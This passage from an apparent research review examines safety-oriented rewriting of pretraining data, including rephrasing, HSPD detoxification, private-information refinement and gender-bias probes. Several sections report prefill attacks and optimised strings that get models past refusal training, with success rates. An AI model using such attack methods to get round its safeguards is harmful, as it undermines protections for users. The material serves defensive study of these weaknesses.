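How much rephrasing helps depends on the starting point. Compared with raw data, deleting the harmful pages and adding the rephrased ones lowered the ASR by 5.2 points, about a sixth of the total fall of roughly 30 points. Compared with the safest subset, adding rephrased pages lowered the ASR by 10.2 points, or 29% of a fall of about 35 points. The first comparison is relevant to a developer who would otherwise keep harmful text, and the second to one who would otherwise delete it.

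Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but it added only 5.1 points, the least of the three kinds of rewritten text. Each figure also depends on the order of the steps. If the refusal dialogues had come first, the rephrased pages might have added less.

The gain from refusal dialogues is the least surprising, since the test measures whether a model declines harmful requests and the dialogues are examples of doing so. The rephrased pages contain no examples of refusal, so their effect is more interesting. But including them changed the training data in at least three ways at once: it added text about sensitive topics, explanations of why those topics are sensitive, and a great deal of calm, well-organised prose for schoolchildren.

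The experiment does not separate these effects. To do so, researchers could rephrase harmless pages in the same classroom style and leave out the harmful ones. If the ASR fell just as far, the style would explain the drop. They could also make the harmful pages safer in their original style, without adding lessons or explanations. Until someone trains models on such data, the 10.2-point drop is evidence for the combined effect of safer content, classroom style, and added lessons and explanations, not for the effect of safer content alone.

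Sam and colleagues reused these datasets but always kept rephrased pages and refusals together, so their experiment does not settle this either. They instead varied when the rewritten data entered training, introducing it from the start or after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens.

More rewritten text did not reliably make a model safer. Under ordinary sampling, the safest base models trained only on safe text at first, with rewritten data added after 20% or 60% of training. The model given rewritten data from the start trained on the most of it but was less safe. With steered decoding, however, adding the rewritten data early worked best, perhaps because the model had more time to learn what the tag means.

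The model trained with rewritten data from the start also averaged 37.2% on standard tests of ability, compared with 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. Sam and colleagues attribute the small gain to the quality of the synthetic text. If they are right, the style of the rewrites has its own effect, at least on ability.

### When the fact itself is the danger

Reframing deliberately keeps the information in a text, which is a problem if that information is what makes the text harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial medical world where they controlled every fact. They counted a statement as harmless if it went from a drug to its effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", since patients need to know about side effects. Statements that went from a dangerous effect to a drug that causes it were classed as harmful, because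 someone who wants to hurt another person could use them to choose a drug.

They pretrained small models, with 135 million parameters, on different versions of this text and then trained them to refuse harmful questions. To attack a model, they wrote the first word of its answer and let it continue. The attack produced a harmful answer 30.6% of the time when the corpus left out the harmful statements, and 43.0% of the time when the corpus kept them but described the outcome as dangerous.

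Deletion did not bring the rate of successful attacks close to zero because a model can reverse the permitted statements. A model that learns drug B leads to heart failure can give drug B as an answer to the harmful question. Rewriting did worse, probably because it restated the same link in the direction that answers the harmful question more directly, with a warning attached. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome nearly eliminated successful attacks, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Deleting the harmful statements and adding a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each remaining passage worked best, reducing the rate to 7.6% and leaving accuracy at 75.0%.

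This order reverses the one in the Safety Pretraining ablation, where rephrasing beat deletion by ten points. The two experiments differ in many ways, including that Li and colleagues used one fixed template for their warnings and models less than a tenth of the size. But the kind of harm probably matters too. In the medical world, the harmful part is a fact, which the rewrite preserves. Web pages with scores of 1 to 3 are mostly rude, prejudiced or upsetting, and reframing can change that.

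*Deep Ignorance* makes a similar distinction for deletion, which seems to work against dangerous knowledge but not against compliance with harmful requests. One suggested reason is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it. On this view, a recipe for a weapon should have its content changed or be deleted, while a racist account of a historical event is better suited to reframing.

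### Rewriting hate speech token by token

Shao and colleagues stay much closer to the original text. Their method, Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD), combines a prompt, a change to how the rewriting model chooses words, and a final selection among several candidate rewrites.

The prompt instructs a language model to turn harmful text into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". Its only example changes "this is a terrible fact" to "this is a bad fact", and many of the results likewise change only the tone. For example, one original post uses a slur to claim that Jews are in charge, and the rewrite, "the Jews have taken control", removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory.

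For the second part, the researchers train a small "toxic model" of 0.5 billion parameters on the hate speech. While the main model writes, the toxic model also predicts the next token. If the toxic model gives a token a much higher probability than the main model does, that token is probably part of the abuse, so the method lowers its probability. This is a form of contrastive decoding, which uses one model's predictions to correct another's.

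A language model gives each possible next token *i* a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If *sᵢ* is the main model's logit and *tᵢ* the toxic model's, HSPD uses

*s′ᵢ* = *sᵢ* − α *mᵢ* |*tᵢ*|.

The switch *mᵢ* is 1 for the tokens that the method suppresses and 0 for all others. The strength α depends on the distance δ between the two models' predictions at that point in the text:

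α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).

If the models agree, δ and α are zero and the logits stay the same. As the models diverge, α rises towards 1. The method also uses α as the share of the vocabulary to suppress, with a minimum of 10 tokens and a maximum of half the vocabulary. It picks the tokens whose log-probability under the toxic model most exceeds their log-probability under the main model.

If α is 0.4 and an insult has a logit of 8 in the main model and 10 in the toxic model, its new logit is 8 − 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logit, the insult becomes about 55 times less likely relative to any token whose logit doesn't change.

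In the third part, the program produces 18 candidates for each text, three at each of six levels of randomness. It scores every candidate by

λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) similarity,

with λ set to 0.5, and keeps the best. A classifier supplies the toxicity, and a separate model measures how close the candidate's meaning is to the original. Because the formula adds the two, closeness can make up for toxicity. A candidate with a toxicity of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.825 and beats one with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.7, which scores 0.80.

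To test the rewrites, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned several finished models on 640 of them. They then measured toxicity probability, the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation. The results below are for the hate speech categories that the rewriting covered: gender, sexual orientation, race and religion.

| Fine-tuned model | Untreated | Rewrites from prompting alone | Rewrites from HSPD |
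|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The paper's method reduced GPT2-XL's score from 0.54 for the untouched model to 0.18. The abstract reports a smaller reduction, from 0.42 to 0.18, because it compares the method with the best rival methods instead of the untouched model.

For GPT2-XL, most of the reduction in toxicity came from contrastive decoding, which lowered toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.26 when added to the prompt. Choosing the best of three candidates then raised it slightly, to 0.28, as expected when the selection formula also rewards similarity. The full method, with more candidates and more levels of randomness, reached 0.18.

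For the other three models, prompting without contrastive decoding achieved between 79% and 95% of the total fall. For LLaMA2-7B, an older form of contrastive decoding scored 0.15, slightly better than HSPD. It is unclear why GPT2-XL benefited so little from the prompt alone.

HSPD clearly helped when a model with 3 billion parameters did the rewriting, but it made almost no difference with a 7-billion-parameter model. A developer with a capable rewriter may therefore need little more than a good prompt, and could then skip HSPD, which also makes the fine-tuned models less fluent and less varied.

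Yu and colleagues warn that models trained to be safe often refuse when prompted to rewrite abusive text, or restructure the whole text when changing a few words would be enough. But Shao and colleagues found no refusals in their rewrites after searching for typical refusal phrases and checking the matches by hand.

These figures come from fine-tuning four models, which had already learned from ordinary web text, on 640 short passages of rewritten hate speech. They show that a small amount of such text can make a finished model's output less toxic, but not how a model would behave if its developer had rewritten the hate speech in its pretraining corpus. The comparisons also lack a model fine-tuned on 640 ordinary polite texts, which might have become less toxic too.

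### Meeting a criterion with the least change

Google DeepMind researchers have put the idea of a faithful rewrite into a formula. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, take an original text *x* and look for a rewrite *y* that solves this problem:

minimise Δ(*x*, *y*) subject to *h*(*y*) = 1.

The function *h* equals 1 if the text meets a chosen criterion, such as containing no abuse, and 0 otherwise. Δ measures the distance between the two texts. Here the text must meet the criterion, whereas the HSPD formula lets similarity compensate for some toxicity.

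A gender swap fits this definition well. If the criterion is that a sentence refers to a man and the distance is the number of changed words, the best rewrite of "The nurse finished her shift" only changes "her" to "his". Rephrasing a web page as a conversation between parent and child does not fit, because it changes far more than is needed to make the page safe.

In practice, Jiang and colleagues describe the criterion to a language model and tell it to preserve everything else, rather than calculating the distance. The quality of the result therefore depends on how well the model follows instructions.

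Their clearest evidence that this can work comes from an experiment on private information, where the rewriter has to change content. They invented 10,000 companies, each with a current chief executive whose name was public and an incoming one whose name was secret. They then trained small models on three versions of the data and asked the models for names.

| Training data | Correct on public facts | Correct on private facts |
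|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted by a commercial detection service | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 25% | 0% |

The commercial service removed every personal name as private, while the language model could tell from the context which names to replace. A model trained on the language model's rewrites therefore answered about four fifths as many questions about public facts correctly as one trained on the original data, and it answered none about private facts correctly. The data were artificial, with each secret in a clearly labelled field. Harmful web text rarely separates what to keep from what to remove this clearly.

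For the detoxification experiment, Jiang and colleagues took 100,000 pairs of posts and replies from the politics board of 4chan. Gemini Pro 1.5 listed any true facts in each pair, turned each fact into a question and answer, and rewrote the messages in neutral language. For example, it turned a reply that insulted two people and told them to study electric motors into a polite disagreement with the same advice.

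The prompt forbids the model from adding "any extra opinions, judgements, or commentary". Safety Pretraining gives the opposite instruction, requiring an explanation for every sensitive idea. Text rewritten without commentary could help separate the effect of safer wording from the effect of added lessons. But Jiang and colleagues did not measure how models trained on such text respond to harmful requests, so this comparison has not yet been made.

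Rewriting the 4chan posts lowered their average toxicity, as scored by a separate classifier, from 0.19 to 0.13. Harmless conversations that the same Gemini model invented from scratch scored 0.14, so by this measure the rewritten posts were no more toxic than ordinary chat.

The rewrites were also about as varied as the originals. The average overlap in word pairs between two messages was 0.0037 before rewriting and 0.0038 after, compared with 0.012 for the invented conversations. Starting from existing text helps because a model that writes from scratch tends to repeat itself.

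To check whether the rewriting preserved information, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller Gemini model on the rewritten posts and quizzed it on the extracted facts. It answered 92% of the questions correctly, more than before the fine-tuning. However, the quiz is a weak test because a model could answer some of its questions without having read 4chan, such as whether California has good weather and which restaurant serves the Grand Slam menu. The fine-tuned model also sounded more human. Gemini Pro failed to recognise its replies as machine-written 31% of the time, up from 4%.

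Rewriting takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, refining a dataset takes about a third of the computation needed to train a model on it. The developer only has to do this once and can then reuse the refined dataset. Using a smaller model to rewrite the text reduces the computation, and a smaller model can also do better than a large one. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, a model with 8 billion parameters outperformed Gemini Pro 1.5 at removing private information.

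### Use in released models

It is hard to tell how far these methods have spread beyond research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more traditional approach. Beam's developers removed duplicates, filtered harmful and sexual content out of the pretraining corpus, and removed or redacted personal data. After pretraining, they trained a separate model for safety and combined its abilities with those of a more general one. The report's account of data filtering does not mention rephrasing. One report is weak evidence about the rest of the industry, and developers do not always disclose how they prepare their data.

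In June 2026, Li and colleagues described SafeLM, the model from the Safety Pretraining project, as the only publicly available model of its kind. They found that it complied with almost no direct harmful requests. It was much less robust when they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, or when they added a string of characters that a program had optimised to prevent a refusal.

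## Patterns that survive the rewriting of words

SafeLM illustrates that a model can refuse direct harmful requests and still keep much of what testing with those requests was supposed to detect. In 2019, bias researchers documented a similar problem in word vectors that scored zero for gender bias.

### How a bias disappears from its usual measure

The standard measure compares a word's vector with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". With all vectors scaled to length one, the bias of a word *w* is

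*w* · (*he* − *she*),

which is positive for words closer to "he". In vectors trained on Wikipedia, "manager" scores 0.06 and "nurse" −0.10, according to Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*

A simple treatment subtracts the part of each vector that lies along this gender direction, so that every score becomes exactly zero. However, this hardly changes the distances between words. Let *u₁* be the part of a vector *u* along the gender direction and *u₂* the rest. The squared distance between two words is

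‖*u* − *v*‖² = (*u₁* − *v₁*)² + ‖*u₂* − *v₂*‖²,

and the treatment removes only the first term. For "manager" and "nurse" that term is 0.16², or about 0.03, if the gender direction also has length one. Two unrelated words have a squared distance of about 2. So "nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two treatments of this kind, neither of which alters the text. One removes the gender direction from trained word vectors. The other changes the training objective to push gender information into a single position of each vector, and the user then discards that position.

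The researchers took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, leaving out words such as "mother" that have a gender by definition. An algorithm sorted the words into two groups by distance alone. In a second test, a classifier learned the gender of 1,000 words and predicted it for another 4,000, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Test | Direction removed: before | After | New training objective: before | After |
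|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Most of the information about gender remained. The figures come from the most stereotyped words in the vocabulary, so they would probably be lower for ordinary words. But these are also the words that matter most in practice. A program that screens job applications could learn to prefer one group of words to the other without using "he" or "she".

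### What happens when the text itself changes

Rewriting the text should work better than editing vectors, because a model learns its vectors from the text. Grammatical gender is a clean test of this. Italian nouns for things have arbitrary genders, and the words around them agree in gender. For example, *viaggio* ("journey") appears with *lungo*, and *gita* ("trip") with *lunga*. As a result, the vectors for nouns of the same gender end up too close together.

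Gonen and colleagues measured how much more similar the word vectors of same-gender noun pairs were than those of mixed pairs. The gap was 0.057 in Italian and 0.009 for the same pairs in English. Removing the gender direction from the vectors reduced the Italian gap only to 0.049. The researchers then changed the training text, putting all the words around the nouns into one gender, and this removed the effect.

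The method worked only after the researchers fixed several cases that their software had missed. For example, the software listed *delle* and *dei*, the feminine and masculine forms of one very common word, under different dictionary entries, so it did not recognise them as a pair and left both unchanged. Fixing a few frequent words like these greatly improved the results.

The same pattern appears with stereotypes in English. Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated the clustering test on vectors trained on rewritten text and found that plain counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) did not break up the clusters. Swapping names as well as pronouns partly broke them up. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the clusters matched gender, the untreated vectors scored almost 1. Substitution with name swapping lowered the score to 0.42 on news text and 0.61 on Wikipedia.

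A longer list of words explains at most part of the improvement. When the researchers gave the same names to a method that edits vectors, the score fell by only 11% on news text and 1% on Wikipedia. Changing the contexts in which a word occurs seems to matter more than how many words a method covers.

Even so, a classifier could recover the gender of 88.9% of the stereotyped words on Wikipedia after name swapping. Some of the remaining associations are harmless. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that "engineer" and "car" may be close because engineers build cars, and a good treatment should preserve that link.

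### A probe of models pretrained on swapped text

The vectors in those experiments give each word one fixed meaning, whereas in BERT and later models a word's representation depends on the sentence it appears in. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) built a probe for such models in *How Far Can It Go?* and applied it to the CDA versions of BERT Large and ALBERT Large that Webster and colleagues had pretrained.

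The probe first learns to separate words that are male or female by definition, such as "king" and "queen". It then predicts the gender associated with about 50 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "carpenter", in sentences that contain no gendered words. In a model without stereotypes, it would be right half the time.

The researchers compared the probe with two common measures of intrinsic bias. An association test measures whether stereotyped words lie closer to the words for one gender. A fill-in test measures how much a word like "doctor" changes the probability of "he" and "she" in a blank. They also tested two other treatments, one that retrains the model to make the vectors of stereotyped words perpendicular to those of gendered words, and one that removes a gender direction from the model's output.

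| Model and treatment | Association test | Fill-in test | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% |
| BERT, CDA | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% |
| BERT, perpendicular vectors | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% |
| BERT, direction removed | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% |
| ALBERT, untreated | 1.72 | 0.87 | 83% |
| ALBERT, CDA | 1.17 | 0.65 | 63% |
| ALBERT, perpendicular vectors | 0.24 | 1.34 | 63% |
| ALBERT, direction removed | 1.72 | 0.19 | 82% |

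Tokpo and colleagues conclude that each treatment hides bias from some measures but not others. Making the vectors perpendicular nearly eliminates bias on the association test but increases it on the fill-in test. Removing a direction has the opposite pattern, with no change on the association test.

CDA improved every score in the table, but by very different amounts. In BERT, the fill-in score fell by more than two thirds, while the probe lost only three points of accuracy. In ALBERT, the fill-in score fell by a quarter and the probe lost twenty points. It is unclear why two related models differ so much. A developer who had measured BERT only with the fill-in test would have greatly overestimated how much bias CDA removed.

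The probe's confidence was also measured, as the average distance of its predictions from 50%. Removing the gender direction from BERT's output cut this from 0.20 to 0.02, yet accuracy barely changed. The signal was faint but still readable, and a classifier trained on the model's output could amplify it, though it would not necessarily do so. Probes also need control experiments before anyone relies on their exact figures.

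### Proxies

A proxy is a feature that lets a model infer something the rewriting was meant to hide. The best-known demonstration is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The researchers deleted each person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mr", then trained classifiers to predict the person's gender from the remaining text.

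The balanced data had as many men as women in each occupation, so occupation alone did not reveal a person's gender. A simple classifier that only checked which words were present still identified gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and a neural network did so 68.2% of the time. The most informative words included "women", "husband" and "mother".

Deleting those words too would not solve the problem, because many words are slightly correlated with gender and weak clues add up. Suppose a word appears in 6% of women's biographies and 2% of men's. In a balanced set, a biography containing that word is about a woman 75% of the time. If it also contains a second, independent word with the same skew, the odds that it is about a woman rise from 3:1 to 9:1, or 90%.

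The proxies affected the classifiers' main task, predicting occupations. Before the deletions, a classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but 54.5% of female ones. Across occupations, this gap between women and men correlated strongly with the share of women in the occupation (0.82 to 0.86, depending on the classifier). Deleting the gendered words narrowed the gaps without much loss of accuracy, but the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74. The neural network also gave more weight to the word "women" once "she" was gone.

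De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a curtain. The jury can't see the candidates but may hear their shoes, so some orchestras also put down a carpet.

They also found that the network trained on biographies without the word "she" still gave the word a lot of weight when it appeared in a test biography. The network had started from word vectors trained on ordinary web text, which already contained the meaning of "she". This finding is relevant to any model fine-tuned on rewritten text, because rewriting the later data did not remove what the network had gained from the earlier data.

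Here too, whether such a treatment counts as a success can depend on the measure. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) changed every first name in the biographies to Camille and put all gendered words into one gender. Their models then labelled more women as surgeons. The share of female surgeons whom the models recognised moved closer to the share for men, but the gap between women and men in how often the label "surgeon" was correct widened.

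### Toxicity in a category that nobody rewrote

Shao and colleagues left disability out of the categories of hate speech they rewrote, then measured how often models fine-tuned on their HSPD rewrites produced toxic text about people with disabilities. If rewriting were as narrow a fix as swapping a short list of words, it should do little to reduce this toxicity.

| Fine-tuned model | Untreated | Rewrites from prompting alone | Rewrites from HSPD |
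|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

For GPT2-XL, toxicity fell by two thirds in the categories that HSPD had rewritten and by just over half in the category it had not. The effect spread much further than in Webster and colleagues' experiment with names, where bias fell by only a fifth for the names they had not swapped. The GPT2-XL result is evidence that rewriting can also reduce toxicity in categories that were not rewritten.

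One likely reason is that abuse of different groups uses many of the same words. A model that learns to avoid certain swear words will avoid them whoever the target is, so the category was only partly new to it. Names have less in common with one another.

Some of the improvement may also come from fine-tuning on clean text of any kind. UniDetox, a rival method, fine-tunes models on text that another model generates, without rewriting anything. It reached 0.18 for OPT-6.7B in the disability category, about the same as HSPD, though it did worse with the other three models.

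A post rewritten in milder words can also keep the old stereotype. One rewritten post still describes a bookseller who feels uneasy whenever a black man enters the shop. It contains no insults, so a word list would not catch it, but it links black men with danger as the original did. This resembles Gonen and Goldberg's finding that associations between the other words remain after the marked words are gone. A model fine-tuned on such posts could score well on toxicity tests and still have learned the prejudice.

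### One classifier in two roles

Another weakness of the toxicity figures is that Detoxify, the classifier that scored the models, also helped choose the rewrites. If Detoxify fails to detect some kinds of hostility, the selection step will tend not to filter them out. The model then learns to write that way, and Detoxify fails to detect the same hostility when scoring the model's output.

Their ablation, which leaves out parts of the method in turn, is somewhat reassuring. Choosing the best of three candidates did not lower GPT2-XL's toxicity in any category. In the disability category, toxicity went from 0.38 to 0.40 when the rewrites came from prompting alone, and from 0.29 to 0.30 with contrastive decoding. The large reduction came from contrastive decoding, which does not use Detoxify.

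The main result comes from choosing among 18 candidates, but the ablation tests no more than three. Toxicity in the disability category fell from 0.30 with three candidates to 0.19 with 18. The 18-candidate run also sampled at six levels of randomness instead of one, so either change could have caused the drop.

Generating more candidates makes it more likely that the classifier will wrongly pass a hostile one. Suppose Detoxify has a 5% chance of passing each hostile rewrite, independently of the others. If all the candidates are hostile, the chance that at least one passes is 14% with three candidates and 60% with 18. The selection formula would often pick that candidate, because a hostile rewrite stays close in meaning to a hostile original.

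The ablation makes it unlikely that the whole improvement is an artefact of Detoxify, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement in the last step is an artefact. A second classifier or human raters could settle this by scoring outputs from the existing models.

### Harmful answers from harmless statements

Safety researchers have also found that harmful behavior can survive rewriting in a way that has no close parallel in the work on word swapping. Language models may "compose seemingly benign knowledge and capabilities into unsafe behaviors", as Li and colleagues put it at a machine learning conference in 2026. On this view, a model trained on a corpus with no harmful documents can still learn to give harmful answers.

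In their artificial medical world, models gave harmful answers by reversing permitted statements about side effects. They could learn to do this from harmless pairs such as "drug A leads to lower blood pressure" and "lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A", which teach the general skill of going from an effect to its cause. A model that applies this skill to a drug that leads to heart failure can say how to cause heart failure, even though no document explains how.

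The experiment shows that this can happen, but its designers supplied many clean examples of both the facts and the reversed pairs. Li and colleagues see SafeLM's weakness under attack as a real-world example. That evidence is less clear because SafeLM also trained on harmful text marked with warning tags, and it may have learned some harmful answers directly.

They accept that a model will learn how to produce harmful answers, so their remedy, Safety Reflection Pretraining, trains it to recognize when it is doing so. A program splits each document into passages of about 100 words. After each passage, a small classifier adds the verdict "safe" or "unsafe". An unsafe verdict includes the type of harm and is followed by a marker that ends the text. Fine-tuning uses the same format. When the finished model writes something harmful, it should produce the verdict "unsafe" and stop.

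The researchers tested this on 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They attacked each model by supplying the first 20 characters of a harmful answer.

| Where the verdicts appear | Attacks that produce a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Most of the protection came from fine-tuning, and verdicts in pretraining alone were useless against this attack. But including verdicts in both stages cut successful attacks by more than half compared with including them only in fine-tuning. One reason may be that this model was trained on verdicts for a much wider range of text. It detected 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the fine-tuning-only model, but raised slightly more false alarms.

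### Facts that no document states

Models can also recover a fact that no document states. Suppose a developer removes a city's name from a corpus but leaves many sentences that each give its distance from some other city. Together the distances identify the city, even though no single sentence does.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this kind of inference with five tasks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data that only implied a piece of information. The models could then state the information and use it in other tasks, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and newer models can probably do this better than either.

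In some cases the fine-tuned models succeeded where a model given the same examples in its prompt failed. A developer therefore can't rule out an inference by pasting the rewritten documents into a prompt and asking a model what they imply.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that language models use facts stated in earlier training data to interpret later examples. Its review of related research adds that models can describe a behaviour they learned only from examples. This suggests that a thousand posts rewritten to be polite but still prejudiced could teach a model the general attitude behind them.

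These experiments used data designed to point to a hidden fact. An ordinary corpus may contain too few clues, or clues too scattered to be useful. For example, when Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered information about weapons out of a pretraining corpus, the model did not infer all of it from the remaining text. Such inference limits what rewriting can achieve, and how much depends on the subject.

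### Which harms are spread out and which sit in one place

A developer needs to know how much of a harm a model could reconstruct from the rest of the corpus. The evidence suggests a rough ranking of harms by this measure.

| Harm | What teaches it to a model | Likely effect of rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| A private fact, such as a secret name | One or a few documents | Removes it, if the rewriter finds every copy |
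| Slurs and insults | Recognisable words in many documents | Removes most of it, even for new targets |
| The prejudice behind an insult | Associations between ordinary words | Weakens it at best |
| A dangerous fact that follows from common knowledge | Harmless statements and general skills | Removes little |

The first row is based on Jiang and colleagues' experiment with secret chief executives. After rewriting, the model could not produce the executives' names, which nothing else in the corpus implied. The third row most closely resembles gender bias, and the lessons of the bias work apply to it most directly. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent of the clustering test on a model pretrained on rewritten hate speech, so the judgement in that row is inferred from gender bias and a few surviving examples.

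Dangerous technical knowledge is divided between the first and last rows. Rewriting can remove an unusual trick that makes a recipe work, since the trick may appear on only three web pages, but it can't remove the underlying chemistry, which is in every textbook.

The two kinds of harm also differ in how much a missed document matters. If a rewriter overlooks 1% of the sentences that carry a stereotype, about 1% of the skew remains, which hardly matters. With a secret, even one surviving copy can be a problem. If the secret appears in five documents and the rewriter has a 1% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 5%. With 500 copies, it is over 99%. A model may not learn a fact from a single mention, but a rewriter with a low average miss rate can still fail on facts that many pages repeat.

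## What information rewriting loses or falsifies

Rewriting can remove useful information or introduce false statements, as well as miss material it should have removed, such as one copy of a secret. It can lose facts, variety of language, text by and about particular groups, and knowledge of the harm itself. Developers usually want to avoid these losses, but they do want to remove information such as instructions for making weapons.

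### False sentences from word swaps

Swapping the gender in a sentence works when the sentence doesn't depend on a person's sex or identity. "The nurse finished her shift" can become "The nurse finished his shift" because it refers to no particular nurse. But in a medical text, a swap could turn "Men over 50 can ask about prostate screening" into "Women over 50 can ask about prostate screening", which is fluent but misleading.

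Tokpo and Calders ran online biographies through Hall Maudslay and colleagues' dictionary program and give two examples of sentences it broke. In one, a woman "received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy". The program changed her to a man and the degrees to "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy", because it swaps "bachelor" even where the word means a degree. In the other, it changed Laura to Anthony, who discovered programming "after teaching herself some Python", because the dictionary lacks the word "herself".

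A language model can detect many such errors, since broken sentences are hard to predict. Tokpo and Calders scored the biographies with a small version of GPT-2. The perplexity was 56.6 for the originals and 72.8 after a swap that left first names unchanged. Swapping the names too lowered it to 59.8, probably because fewer sentences then paired a name like Laura with "he".

A sentence with low perplexity can still be false. Tokpo and Calders's later method, FairFlow, uses an automatically compiled word list that pairs "Henry" with "Elizabeth". That pair would turn "King Henry dissolved the monasteries" into "Queen Elizabeth dissolved the monasteries", which reads well but names the wrong monarch. The list also pairs "Jesus" with "Mary" and "human" with "female". Henry, Richard and Thomas all become Elizabeth, while Elizabeth becomes John, so a second swap would not restore the original names.

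False statements like these do little harm if the text only trains a classifier to recognise professions, but in pretraining they can replace facts. Counterfactual data substitution swaps each document with a probability of 50%. If only one document states a fact about a historical woman, there is a 50% chance that only the false version remains. If five documents state the fact, the chance that no true version remains falls to 1 in 32. But on average half of those documents will now state the false version, so the training data doesn't favour the true one.

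Two-sided counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) always keeps the true version but adds a false one beside it. Lu and colleagues avoided many of these errors by not swapping gendered words that refer to a named person. As the nurse example showed, that rule also leaves more of the bias in place.

### A lynching postcard retold for a child

Language models can drop or invent details, though they rarely write broken sentences. Maini and colleagues print the rewrite of the lynching postcard page to show that their rephrasing preserves essential facts. The original page has a short caption about a mob killing three men in Duluth, Minnesota, and the rewrite is a conversation between a child and a parent.

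| Detail | Caption | Printed part of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" |
| Date | 1920 | "a long time ago" |
| Victims | Three, described as Black | "some people" |
| Scene | Two hanging, one on the ground | People hanging from trees |
| Postcard | A popular kind of souvenir | An old postcard |
| Cause | Not stated | Racism and a lack of respect |

The printed conversation ends with a note that it continues, so some of the omitted details may appear later. Some omissions are also improvements, such as removing the original page's invitation to register and post a comment.

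The trees, however, are an error. The front-page headline in the Duluth Herald, *Infuriated Mob Takes Three Negroes from Police Station* (1920), continues "Hanging Them to Light Pole". The High Plains Reader's *Legacy of a Northern lynching* places that pole on a street corner a block from the jail. The caption doesn't specify where the men were hanged, so the rewriting model probably added a detail common in accounts of other lynchings.

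The omission of the souvenir trade may matter more. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Duluth Lynchings*, thousands of people took part in the mob, and the accusation of rape against the three men was false. Zenith City Press's *Duluth's 1920 Lynchings* reproduces the photograph that became the postcard and confirms that it was sold. The caption's remark that such cards were popular shows how widely the public accepted these killings. The parent says only that "some people" did "very hurtful things", and the printed part does not mention that anyone died.

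The prompt may be part of the cause. It requires every sentence to be safe even out of context, and it is hard to meet that standard while stating plainly that a mob hanged three Black men.

We can't tell from one example how often rephrasing goes wrong in a dataset of 100 billion tokens. But Maini and colleagues chose this example to show the method working, so it is unlikely to be among the worst.

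A model could still learn the missing facts from other pages about Duluth, but those pages may be rewritten too, because software often confuses reports of violence with support for it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) distinguish toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical ones, which discuss it neutrally. They compared GPT-4o's labels for 491 web pages with experts' labels. Of the pages that GPT-4o classified as promoting hate or violence, the experts judged that 27% did not. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak results in this category to pages that merely report an incident.

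Topical pages are also more common than toxic ones. In the web corpora that Mendu and colleagues examined, 3.4–10.6% of the content was topical and 2.1–4.1% toxic. If a scorer can't separate the two, much of the text sent to the rewriter will be legitimate history, journalism and medical advice. The rewriter's errors will then affect many accounts of the same event at once.

### Doubtful claims in neutral language

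Rewriting can also make a claim look more reliable. In a 4chan post that Jiang and colleagues print, the writer jeers that "England has 49% leftists and no leftists voted for brexit". Gemini turned this into a plain statement that "49% of voters in England identify as left-leaning" and that Brexit got no support from this group. The original gives no source, and its jeering tone gives readers reason not to treat the figure as a statistic, but the rewrite sounds like a survey result.

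Another post accuses someone of wanting foreigners to swarm the country. The rewrite tells that person "you are concerned about immigration", which attributes the accuser's fear to the person accused. A toxicity score can't detect this reversal, and a similarity measure might miss it too, because both versions are about immigration and national identity.

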